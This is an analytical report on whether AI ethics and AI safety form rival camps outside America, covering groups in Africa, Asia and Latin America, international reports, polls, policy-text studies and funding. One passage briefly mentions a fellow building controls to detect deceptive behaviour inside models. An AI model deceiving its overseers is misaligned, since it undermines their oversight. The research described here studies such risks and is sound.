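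The ILINA Program's later *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas, the first of which is African policymaking, including the use of data on AI's effects in African countries. Others include the influence of European law on the Global South, protection for whistleblowers, and tests for misuse, which cover surveillance and censorship as well as biological and chemical hazards. Animal welfare is no longer on the list.

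ILINA has widened the safety field to include some of AI ethics, but it does not give ordinary discrimination the same priority. On threats to the Global South, it asks particularly for research on harms that would not occur without the most advanced AI. Loan software that rejects street traders doesn't need an advanced model, so it would probably fall outside that focus. Policy research must also serve "AI safety objectives".

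Some of its members do that work elsewhere. One of its fellows, who writes as ashioyajotham, describes in *Now* (2026) building controls that detect and correct deceptive behaviour inside a model, and testing whether they still work in Swahili. The same fellow also works for Amnesty International Kenya, researching how surveillance tools help to silence activists. In the usual American account of the two camps, different people would do these two kinds of work.

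### AI Safety Asia and a programme in Buenos Aires

AI Safety Asia, founded in Manila in 2024, drew its leaders from both camps. Co-founder Lyantoniette Chua taught on a course for the Center for AI Safety and held several posts at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American group that campaigns on rights and AI (The Org's *Lyantoniette Chua*). The chief executive, Edward Tsoi, came from business and charity work and had served on the board of Amnesty International's Hong Kong section (the World Economic Forum's *Tsoi Mang Hin*). A third founder, Supheakmungkol Sarin, had worked on ethical AI at Google (The Org's *Supheakmungkol Sarin*).

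In October 2024 AI Safety Asia held an online discussion titled "X Risks or Spectrum of Risks?", with "X" short for "existential", and a Philippine state research institute supported the event (DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents virtual roundtable* (2024)). The same question divides the camps in America. AI Safety Asia hopes to address both kinds of risk, by mitigating catastrophic risks and reducing "adverse societal impacts" (Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)*).

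Its projects vary in the same way. One is a platform for working through scenarios such as an AI arms race, mass automation of jobs or an accident with a misaligned system (Paris Peace Forum, *RAISE SEA*, 2025). The organisation also published a study of Southeast Asian policy with Brookings, *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025). Okolo had criticised the safety field's attention to speculative risks but still co-wrote the study with people from AI Safety Asia.

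According to an application on Manifund, AI Safety Asia planned a conference session with a speech by Stuart Russell and speakers from Singapore and Tajikistan. At the end, participants would fill in expressions of interest, and staff would arrange calls with them within two weeks. Such follow-up can turn a conference trip into a lasting relationship with a ministry, which an online course seldom produces.

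Newer groups often begin with problems that local people already recognise. AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, attended by 25 people in the Philippines, started with biased hiring software, election deepfakes and content moderation that misses local context. AI Safety Zambia, founded in 2026, invites the public to report scams, deepfakes and discrimination, and offers to attack companies' AI systems to find weaknesses. Both groups may have chosen these examples partly to attract members, but their members will still learn that discrimination is part of AI safety.

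AI Safety Argentina has stayed closer to technical research. Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé organised scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires that match students with established researchers, and Open Philanthropy paid for them under a programme on risks from transformative AI (Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina*). University researchers supervising a few students rarely need to take a position on AI ethics.

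### Fellowships and partners on the ethics side

AI ethics has also spread through fellowships, but these often go to people with established careers. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI gave a fellowship to Angela Oduor Lungati, who already ran Ushahidi, a Kenyan organisation whose software lets communities collect and share information (Institute for Ethics in AI's *Angela Oduor Lungati joins the Accelerator Fellowship Programme*). Globethics' *Nancy Muriithi* describes a 2026 fellow in Nairobi who oversees security for 15 financial subsidiaries and founded her own consultancy. ILINA and BlueDot instead look for students and career changers. If these examples are typical, the safety side is better placed to create new specialists abroad, while the ethics side gives more influence to people who would have been active anyway.

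Rights organisations also have much older networks. Amnesty International, founded in London, had national sections long before anyone campaigned about AI. Those sections could take up surveillance software as a new case of an old problem, without having to convince anyone that it was dangerous. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, instead hired researchers who could stay in their own countries and communities.

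Ethics organisations abroad sometimes also take part in safety institutions. Dominic Ligot, the founder of Data and AI Ethics PH, represents the Philippines on the expert panel for the British-backed report on advanced AI safety. His government apparently considered someone from AI ethics suitable for the role.

### Groups that began in Europe

Neither camp spread only from the United States and Britain. PauseAI, whose supporters demonstrate for a halt to the most advanced AI development, began in the Netherlands. Among the rights groups, AlgorithmWatch started in Berlin, Jinbonet started in South Korea, and European privacy and civil liberties groups set up their own network, European Digital Rights (EDRi).

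France has two safety organisations with international influence, SaferAI and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). CeSIA is a Paris non-profit that does technical research and advises policymakers on major AI risks. The two organisations have campaigned over the EU's AI Act and helped to write or organise two of the field's main international documents, so Europeans are now spreading AI safety abroad as well as adopting it from elsewhere.

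### More countries and fewer topics

The International AI Safety Report is a good place to check whether the safety agenda changes when other countries join. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the advisory panel for the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia and China were represented. The outside reviewers included the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Safety Asia and India's Digital Futures Lab, several of which work mainly on AI ethics.

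Yet the new edition covers less of AI ethics than the first. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to "emerging risks", those arising from the most advanced capabilities. They acknowledge that the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They kept sexual deepfakes, fraud, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy, along with cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Campaigners who quoted the first edition against the EU's Code of Practice would find much less they could use in the second.

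The panel could do little to prevent this, because it gave technical feedback while the writers had full discretion over the content. Of the 24 people in the main writing group, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Lucia Velasco of Maastricht University had employers clearly outside Britain and North America. The lead writers and chapter leads were more European, with people from SaferAI and institutes in France and Germany. But nobody in these roles worked for an African, Latin American or Indian institution.

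A foreword let India's government state its priorities without changing the report's research. In it, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, connected safety with inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. He also mentioned concentration of power as one of the report's subjects, although the report has no chapter or section on it.

Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to complement other work, including that of the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, which could look at the broader concerns. This division of labour is sensible and not hostile to AI ethics, but a problem such as biased behaviour in a very capable model may be addressed by neither body. It also separated the two fields more sharply at the international level, while groups in Nairobi and Manila were combining them.

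### What the Red Lines campaign added

The Global Call for AI Red Lines went in the opposite direction. CeSIA, The Future Society and Russell's research centre at Berkeley launched it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, asking governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch (Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025)). The campaign's website later listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

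The 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety was only about extinction. The Global Call for AI Red Lines also warns of disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations", alongside engineered pandemics and the loss of human control. Its six examples of uses that governments might ban are:

- letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
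- mass surveillance and social scoring
- systems that pretend to be human
- sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children
- persuasion of large populations at a level beyond human experts.

Safety organisations revived three of the red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann had proposed for Europe's guidelines, those on autonomous weapons, social scoring and hidden AI.

The signatories are unusually mixed. The Center for AI Safety, PauseAI and Effective Altruism Sweden signed, but so did Rachel Adams, the AI industry critic Kate Crawford, and the head of Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights organisation. The Dutch organisation ALLAI and the director of Reporters Without Borders also signed, though both organisations had criticised the EU's Code of Practice for neglecting rights. The Chinese signatories included Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao.

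It is less certain that these people changed the agenda. People normally sign a finished text, so the organisers must have decided to include human rights before most of the signatories joined, perhaps to attract them. The campaign also endorses no specific red line, which made it easier for people with different priorities to sign. None of the six examples deals with biased hiring software or the treatment of data workers. The launch statement calls recent suicides and delusions connected with AI "only early glimpses of far greater dangers", a ranking that many ethics researchers would reject.

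### Disagreement inside the same groups

Some of the American argument did spread abroad. At the launch of the Cape Town hub, Okolo said that Western-centred approaches had dominated mainstream AI safety and often excluded "the lived realities of the Global South" (UCT News' *UCT launches African hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025)). But she was giving the keynote speech at an AI safety hub, and she wanted tests in more languages and investment in African infrastructure.

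A discussion at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which AI Safety South Africa helped to organise, went further. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), the panellist Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, argued that the real existential threats to Africa were immediate ones, to democracy, social harmony and people's ability to act for themselves. He also objected to systems that extract African data and concentrate the value elsewhere, but he accepted that some scientists should study AI that escapes control. Others on the panel also spoke mainly about immediate risks, such as disinformation campaigns against women in politics.

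Thigo uses "existential" in a sense that leaves out human extinction. Many safety researchers would consider this a serious loss, because extinction, unlike damage to a democracy, can't be reversed. Still, an organisation devoted to catastrophic risk gave him a platform to say this, and the panel treated his view as a contribution to AI safety. In the American dispute, people usually use the same view to argue against the field.

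Safety groups can also share the ethics side's suspicion of rich donors. Before accepting money from Open Philanthropy, the local safety group AISIG published an account of Open Philanthropy's main funders, including Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune from Facebook. AISIG decided to accept the grant because it came without conditions.

This friendliness may partly reflect the need for funding. A small group that depends on foreign grants has little to gain from attacking either side, and it may want to sound concerned about extinction to one donor and about exclusion to another. Critics who consider AI safety a distraction are also unlikely to apply for its fellowships or sit on its panels, so someone studying only safety organisations could easily miss them. The overview of Latin America on the Effective Altruism Forum does report such critics, who follow Gebru.

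## Surveys, guidelines and research papers compared across countries

Studying individual organisations can miss people with no ties to them, such as critics who would never apply for a safety fellowship. Surveys, guidelines, policy texts and research papers cover far more people, and researchers can compare them between countries. But most of this evidence would look much the same whether or not a country had rival camps.

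### Public worries about jobs and extinction

In August 2025 YouGov asked people in nine Western countries about AI's present effects and human extinction. According to YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*, people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were generally more negative about AI's effects in 17 areas of life than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In every country the most common view, held by 45% to 66%, was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Far fewer people, 9% to 16%, chose robots or AI when asked to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

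The extinction figure is low partly because of what the question asked. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone can agree with that and still think three other dangers are more likely to kill everyone. Agreement also varies by question in *AI Public Opinion Polling*, Ready Research's database of poll results. It is 61.6% for questions about superintelligence and loss of control and 49.2% for questions about concern over extinction or catastrophe, with each group covering ten countries. It is 28.2% for questions about how people perceive the risk of extinction, but those cover only two countries.

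A poll by the British research firm Public First covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including poorer ones such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam. GZERO Media (2026) reports that job losses, loss of human control and misuse were all among the most common fears. Many people described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. Across these countries as a whole, the public evidently worries about subjects from both AI ethics and AI safety.

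National averages don't show whether the same people have both worries. Suppose that 60% of a country's people fear job losses and 40% fear loss of control. The share with both fears could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, and would be 24% if the fears were unrelated (0.6 × 0.4). To show whether the two fears go together, a pollster would have to report how many people have both, and whether that is more or less than chance would produce. YouGov asked the same people about both subjects, so it could calculate this, but its published summary gives only averages for each country.

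Even a strong overlap would be hard to interpret, because people who dislike AI in general may agree with every worry a pollster suggests. Latent profile analysis is a better method because it groups people by their whole pattern of answers. It could reveal, for example, a group that fears extinction but isn't worried about discrimination. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) argues that survey researchers have almost always analysed each attitude separately and could have missed such groups.

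Some results suggest that the public doesn't divide the subject as specialists do. Seismic, a foundation that tries to mobilise people over AI risk, surveyed 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, people expected AI's greatest benefit to be in biosecurity and pandemic prevention, whereas AI safety researchers list biological weapons among their main fears. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that those about existential risk did worst. People can believe a warning and still not want to join a campaign, so this result doesn't show that they rejected the danger. Two of the researchers work for Seismic, so they had a practical interest in finding the most effective message.

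Larger surveys often ask about AI in general. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were concerned or excited about the growing use of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* combines several such surveys and finds the most optimism in Southeast Asia. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* finds distrust almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety has been loudest in those countries, but general distrust could just as easily unite the two sides as divide them.

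A survey of the public can show at most the first sign of a division into camps, which is separate concerns, because most people have no ties to AI research institutes, funders or conferences.

### Safety and fairness in the same guidelines

*A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI*, by Brown, Larasati and colleagues, summarises three studies that counted the principles in AI guidelines. In one of them, from 2019, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena identified 11 principles in about 85 documents, mostly from companies and governments. The five most common were transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Avoiding harm is the closest of these to safety, so the basic concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety were already common in guidelines four years before the pause letter.

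Two principles can each be common without appearing in the same documents, so separate counts don't measure how often they occur together. However, the EU's 2019 guidelines, Japan's definition of AI safety and China's safety framework, all described earlier, include fairness or discrimination alongside technical safety, as does an American risk management framework.

Guidelines can also mean different things by the same principle. In the 2019 count, justice mostly meant avoiding unwanted bias, and only six documents mentioned solidarity, which includes effects on jobs and sharing the benefits of AI. In 2020 Fjeld and colleagues found eight themes in 36 documents, but only 33% of the documents considered long-term effects and access to technology. In 2022 Franzke examined 70 guidelines and found that most focused on the quality of the technology and did not seriously consider whether some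 of it should not exist. A guideline can therefore include fairness and safety but leave out what people on either side care about most, such as corporate power or human extinction.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, collected in April 2024. Readers of both languages went through each document line by line and labelled every passage by the risks it discussed. They then judged how far the two countries agreed on each risk, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category except privacy. The judgments are partly subjective, because the team settled disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate how often its members had initially agreed.

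The study also spans both fields. Its contributors include people from the Safe AI Forum and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and they published it at the ethics conference FAccT.

### Word networks in European, American and Chinese policy

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts from the EU, the United States and China by measuring which words occur near each other. The texts date from 2023 to 2025 and include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

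They moved a 15-word window through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. After removing weak connections, they had a network in which each term is a point and each remaining connection is a line. A term's *degree centrality* is the share of the other terms it is connected to, so a term connected to every other term scores 1.

The published scores are all very close to multiples of 1/49, which implies that each network had 50 terms. The table lists the five terms with the most connections in each network, with the implied number in brackets.

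| EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| High risk: 0.367 (18) | Risk: 0.388 (19) | 安全: 0.286 (14) |
| AI system: 0.327 (16) | AI: 0.367 (18) | AI: 0.245 (12) |
| Right: 0.306 (15) | Right: 0.367 (18) | Model: 0.225 (11) |
| Fundamental rights: 0.306 (15) | Privacy: 0.347 (17) | Exploration: 0.163 (8) |
| Trustworthy AI: 0.286 (14) | Automated system: 0.327 (16) | Service provider: 0.163 (8) |

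"High risk" and "fundamental rights" are both central in the European texts, as one would expect from the AI Act. "Right" is even better connected in the American texts, and privacy is close behind. The American texts appear to combine rights and risk without difficulty, even though they date from the years when the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety was most public. Official texts that combine the two concerns therefore don't prove that a country has no opposing camps.

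Similarly, the declaration from Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 mentions human rights, privacy and fairness as well as catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out. Both the United States and China signed it.

The score for 安全, the Chinese word for both safety and security, may be slightly inflated. Guo and Zhang applied a more lenient rule to a few important terms, including "AI" and "safety", to stop very common words from losing their connections. But "safety" didn't reach the top five in the European or American texts, so the prominence of 安全 in China is probably real.

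Guo and Zhang also measured which words are most closely associated with "safety". On their scale, 0 means two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always occur together. The closest word is "health" in the European texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American texts (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.242). They conclude that Europe treats AI as a product to certify, America as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. In their view, governments that agree on "AI safety" may be regulating different things.

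The American part of this conclusion rests on very little evidence. The published scores imply about 2,000 windows for the American corpus, compared with about 7,400 for the European and 6,200 for the Chinese. If the window moves one word at a time, a word used once falls within 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 American windows, 14 of them with "safety", so the finding may depend on a single use of the word. "AI ethics" is also among the six terms closest to "safety" in the American texts (0.206), but this probably comes from only two uses, so it is weak evidence that the terms are linked in the country best known for separating them.

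Siddiqui and colleagues found much more agreement between America and China than Guo and Zhang did, although many of the documents were of the same kind. Siddiqui's team judged what each passage meant, whereas Guo and Zhang measured which words appeared near each other. Neither method examines the people who wrote the documents, so neither can detect rival communities among them.

### Chinese and European papers on AI ethics

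Jiang's master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (2025), compared 844 papers from Chinese institutions with 598 from EU institutions, all published between 2015 and 2024. The Chinese papers came from the country's main academic database, and the European papers, all in English, came from Web of Science. Jiang used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify whether each paper discussed each of 29 topics.

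Chinese and European scholars both wrote about human autonomy and privacy. Chinese scholars paid more attention to security and "uncontrollability", meaning AI that escapes human control, while European scholars focused more on transparency, fairness and inclusivity. In the later years Chinese scholars wrote more about fairness, transparency and privacy, and Chinese scientists wrote more about severe harm.

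Chinese scholars therefore discuss loss of control in papers on AI ethics, which is good evidence that they don't leave the subject to a separate field. This fits the official Chinese documents that address ethics and loss of control together. But Jiang collected only papers on AI ethics, so the sample would exclude papers by any separate group of Chinese safety researchers who ignored ethics.

The comparison between China and Europe has several other weaknesses:

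- Social scientists wrote 705 of the 844 Chinese papers (84%) but only 271 of the 598 European ones (45%). Some differences between the regions may really be differences between disciplines.
- The model looked for "security" in the European papers and for 安全性, a form of 安全, in the Chinese ones. A Chinese paper about safety could count as a paper on security while a similar European paper did not.
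- Jiang reports that European interest in uncontrollability faded after 2019, but there are only 23 European papers from before 2020.
- Jiang checked the model against 78 papers labelled by hand, with ten or fewer for each combination of region, discipline and period. Accuracy reached the chosen standard in 72.8% of cases.

The correction for the model's errors was also crude. If the model had been right about a topic at least half the time in the sample papers, Jiang kept all its positive answers for that group of papers, and otherwise changed them all to negative. This could remove a topic entirely from one group or leave many mistakes in place.

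Jiang attributes the Chinese interest in security partly to Confucian ideas about social stability. That may be right, but the translation of "security" and the larger share of social scientists are simpler explanations that the study doesn't rule out.

### Separate Chinese and American citations

Researchers in two countries can have similar concerns and still cite each other's work relatively little. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) examines citations in papers from the NeurIPS conference between 2012 and 2021. American institutions produced 60% of the papers in the final sample but received 34% of the citations in Chinese papers, while Chinese institutions produced 34% of the sample and received 9% of the citations in American papers. Americans cited European papers more often than Chinese ones, although the sample had about six times as many Chinese papers.

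The real separation is probably smaller. Many of the cited papers were older or came from outside NeurIPS, and older papers are less likely to be Chinese. The researchers also left out papers with contributors from more than one region, which removed some of the people most likely to cite both sides. Only 1,792 of the 9,460 papers remained after this and other exclusions.

The study covers machine learning in general, but some of its examples concern ethics. Duke University withdrew a set of surveillance videos because researchers had not obtained consent from the students in them, yet researchers in China continued to use it. None of the people who drafted a code of ethics for NeurIPS was based in Asia at the time. Zhao and colleagues complain that American researchers never debated consent with their Chinese colleagues, so nobody knows whether the Americans could have persuaded them.

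This separation between countries could be mistaken for a division between AI ethics and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network covers all countries together. Suppose that Chinese researchers write mostly with one another and mostly on subjects such as robustness. Their partnerships would count as ties within safety, even if they worked together because they shared a language and were near one another, and had no opinion about AI ethics. More Chinese papers would then make the two fields look further apart. A fair test would first compare researchers within each country.

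### Where the sampled safety institutions are

The choice of institutions can create a similar problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 1,397 of the 1,780 safety papers in their map of the two fields from selected laboratories and individual researchers. A footnote lists 34 organisations and one series of workshops without their locations, but most are well known, so readers can count them by headquarters.

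| Headquarters | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND, Redwood Research |
| Britain | 11 | DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the AI Security Institute |
| Elsewhere | 5 | Mila in Canada, a research group in Prague, ALTER in Israel, two groups at Tsinghua University |
| Hard to assign to one country | 2 | Apart Research, Timaeus |

Five to seven of the 34 organisations (15% to 21%) are therefore outside the United States and Britain. None is in Africa, Latin America, India, Japan or South Korea. The list also omits several organisations that matter a great deal in their own countries, including Concordia AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and France's SaferAI and CeSIA. Going by Concordia AI's database, China has far more safety research than two groups can represent.

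Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their selection may be biased. They chose laboratories that earlier studies had cited. This is a sensible way to find well-known safety work, but it tends to lead from one English-speaking institution to another. For AI ethics they used two conferences that accept papers from anywhere, though Zhao and colleagues report that one of them, FAccT, has a heavy representation of Americans and hardly any Chinese researchers.

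The bias could make the division look larger than it is. An organisation founded to work on AI safety is more likely to appear in surveys of the field than a university group that studies both biased and uncontrollable models. The method would therefore miss many of the people who matter most outside the English-speaking world, where several groups combine the two subjects. But the study also excludes blog posts, so it may understate open hostility.

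The count is by institution, not by paper, and one large company can publish more papers than a dozen small groups do. Even so, the sample is a much better guide to the safety field in America and Britain than to the division between ethics and safety in other countries.

### A study that could measure the division in each country

The studies described here each cover part of the question. To measure the division properly, researchers would have to apply one method separately to several countries, including the United States and Britain for comparison. They would need to look for all five signs:

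- Separate concerns: collect papers on harm from AI in each country's own databases and languages, without searching for "ethics" or "safety" alone. Readers who know the language should check the labels, and a paper should be able to count as both, or as neither.
- Separate people: compare co-authorship and citations within each country with what chance would produce there. Papers that two people wrote together should not count towards their labels when the researchers test the tie between them.
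- Separate institutions: record where each person works and which conferences they attend.
- Separate funders: record who pays for each person's work.
- Open quarrel: examine the local press, social media and blogs, and ask researchers privately what they think of the other field.

Private interviews would be especially important in China, where people may not be free to attack each other's work in public. They would also be the best method in countries with very few safety researchers. If a country has only ten, one joint project can change its network completely, but an interviewer can ask all ten whether they regard AI ethics researchers as colleagues or rivals.

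## Funding, media and universities as causes

The most popular explanation for the division is funding. On this account, technology billionaires paid for a separate field of AI safety, established foundations paid for AI ethics, and the two fields grew apart because they had different funders.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation close to the liberal Free Democrats, writes that the discussion of existential risk "did not arise organically". It blames a network around effective altruism, and names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried among the billionaires who put hundreds of millions of dollars into organisations that study the risk. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools foundations' money and gives it to campaign groups, made a similar claim in *Who’s funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). It was especially worried about the Future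 of Life Institute, which it said got most of its money from Elon Musk's foundation. It feared that policymakers would take the institute's call for a pause as the view of all civil society, and overlook groups that work on fundamental rights.

The fund's grantees compete with safety organisations for policymakers' attention, so it is not a neutral source. AI ethics has also had wealthy donors, so if dependence on donors makes a field artificial, that applies to AI ethics as well as AI safety. According to the fund's own review, American foundations' major push into technology and society began in about 2017. Several of them began to support work on biased AI in 2020, after police killings of African Americans.

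### What the two sets of donors give

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how much the main safety funders gave in 2025 and what they may give in 2026.

| Safety funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
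| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

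These six funders gave about $535 million in 2025 and may give $1.75 billion in 2026, though some money may be counted twice. Many of the figures are guesses. The compiler estimated Longview's total for 2026 by doubling its growth in the first half of the year. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 covers only published grants from two of its funds, so the true sum may be higher. The digest leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which also makes grants.

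On the other side, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, have formed a coalition called Humanity AI. They have committed $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* lists five areas in which they can make grants: democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. Only part of this is AI ethics in the usual sense. The coalition has started slowly, with more than $18 million in new grants and a planned $10 million open call, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

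Coefficient Giving alone spent about four times as much on AI safety in 2025 as Humanity AI plans to spend on everything in an average year. The ratio of total funding between the two fields is uncertain, because the ten foundations in Humanity AI may also fund AI ethics separately, and universities pay many of the people who study fairness.

None of the ten founders of Humanity AI is among the 11 funders in the digest. This is better evidence that the two camps have separate funders than their accusations about each other's money. In the newsletter article *Closing the Gap*, Leclerc suggests that the divide is sharper among funders than among researchers. That seems likely, since about half of the regular authors in Roytburg and Miller's network have published on both fields' topics.

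### Where the money goes

The digest doesn't give the share of the money that stays in the United States and Britain. Adding up the grants in the funders' databases by the recipient's country could provide a rough estimate. Coefficient Giving lists 226 grants for 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89. However, the recipient's country can differ from that of the person the grant supports. A grant to a British training organisation may pay for a student in Lagos, and a grant to a Cape Town fellowship may pay for a visiting American.

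Limited evidence suggests that the United States and Britain receive most of the funding. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance is open to applicants from anywhere, but says that charities outside the United States may face extra checks. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving granted a total of $411,000 to AI Safety South Africa and to Cecil Abungu in Kenya, about a thousandth of what it gave to AI safety in 2025. Funding for AI ethics also has an American focus. Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* describes the purpose of Humanity AI as giving "regular Americans" a say in how AI shapes society.

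Europe has its own pooled fund, but it is much smaller. The European AI & Society Fund began in September 2020 with a call worth €1 million, according to idw's *New European AI Fund to shape the direction of AI in Europe* (2020). The fund says on its website that it has since distributed more than €14.5 million to 70 organisations and 14 fellows, though an announcement, *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, puts the total at €13.6 million. In 2025, Coefficient Giving spent about as much on AI safety every two weeks as the fund has distributed in total.

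Seven of the European AI & Society Fund's 17 listed partners are American, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Hewlett. An eighth partner, Luminate, belongs to the same family of organisations as the Omidyar Network. Several of the foundations that fund AI ethics in America therefore also fund similar work in Europe.

However, the recipients in Europe are often not AI organisations. According to its *Annual report 2025*, more than half of the groups the fund supported that year worked on social or environmental justice. In the 2023 review, few foundations had programmes explicitly on AI, and most described their work as support for democracy. A migrants' rights group that receives one grant to examine border surveillance has little reason to join the AI ethics camp.

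Language also affects who gets money. The fund found German groups much better served than Spanish and Polish ones, which published mostly in their own languages and had trouble becoming known to foundations.

### Public money in Europe and China

European governments spend far more than European foundations. EU4Moldova's *Horizon Europe* (2026) reports two new calls for research proposals worth €307.3 million. Of this, €221.8 million is for trustworthy AI services, data services and European "strategic autonomy", about 15 times everything the European AI & Society Fund has given away. Most of it will probably go to building technology rather than studying its harms, so not all of it counts as support for AI ethics or AI safety.

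Campaigners can rarely get this money. Some of the fund's grantees didn't apply for European Commission grants because of the paperwork, and research institutes usually win the grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The fund complained that one call, on the "human-friendly deployment" of AI, didn't mention civil society organisations.

In China, much of the work on AI ethics and AI safety takes place in state bodies such as CAICT, whose staff don't need grants from Jaan Tallinn or the Ford Foundation. Without a figure for Chinese public spending on the two fields, it can't be compared with American philanthropic funding.

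Public funding may make a division less likely because its official terms are broad. A laboratory can apply for "trustworthy AI" funding to work on robustness, fairness or both. An American researcher who depends on philanthropy is more likely to have to convince a donor with a particular theory of what matters. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, and Jaan Tallinn publishes priorities that include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Such donors can shape a field without telling researchers what to conclude.

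### Checking the donors' influence against dates and places

If separate donors caused the division, it should have widened after their money arrived. It should also be weak in countries the money doesn't reach, and appear in countries that have only recently begun to receive it.

Safety papers and ethics papers became more alike during the same years that safety donors became much richer, which contradicts the donor explanation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this by using a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing safety and ethics papers from the same year. The change came mainly from safety papers moving towards ethics papers. But the similarity may be superficial. They suspect that AI writing tools are making all scientific prose sound the same. Both fields have also turned to language models as their main subject,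 so their abstracts will share many words whatever their writers think of each other.

Hostility between the two communities may have followed a different course from the papers, and nobody seems to have measured it year by year. Häggström recounts a talk from November 2022 by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety. Aaronson said the two communities "despise each other", though only months earlier he had thought AI ethics and AI safety were more or less the same thing. So the dislike was already strong before the release of ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, although a well-informed computer scientist could still have missed it. But it was no older than the funding. The American foundations had made their push into AI in about 2017, and Tallinn's fund dates from 2019.

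China, Japan and South Korea fit the funding explanation better. They have no obvious rival camps, and none of them seems to receive much money from either set of donors. But they also differ from the United States in language, press and politics, so they only weakly support any one cause.

Members of the European Commission's expert group quarrelled over long-term risks even though the Commission had appointed all of them and the European AI & Society Fund didn't yet exist. So people can quarrel about superintelligence without competing for grants. The dispute didn't produce two sets of organisations, and a lack of money may be one reason. Philosophers with university salaries can return to their departments after an argument, but they need a donor to found a rival institute.

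The donor explanation is weakest in countries that safety funding has only recently reached. Safety donors have funded groups in Nairobi, Cape Town and Buenos Aires, and the groups in the two African cities have taken up some of the concerns of AI ethics instead of attacking them. A defender of the explanation could reply that the sums are too small and the groups too young, since an organisation running on $117,000 has good reason to avoid making enemies. A fair test would need enough money from both sides for people to spend whole careers in one field.

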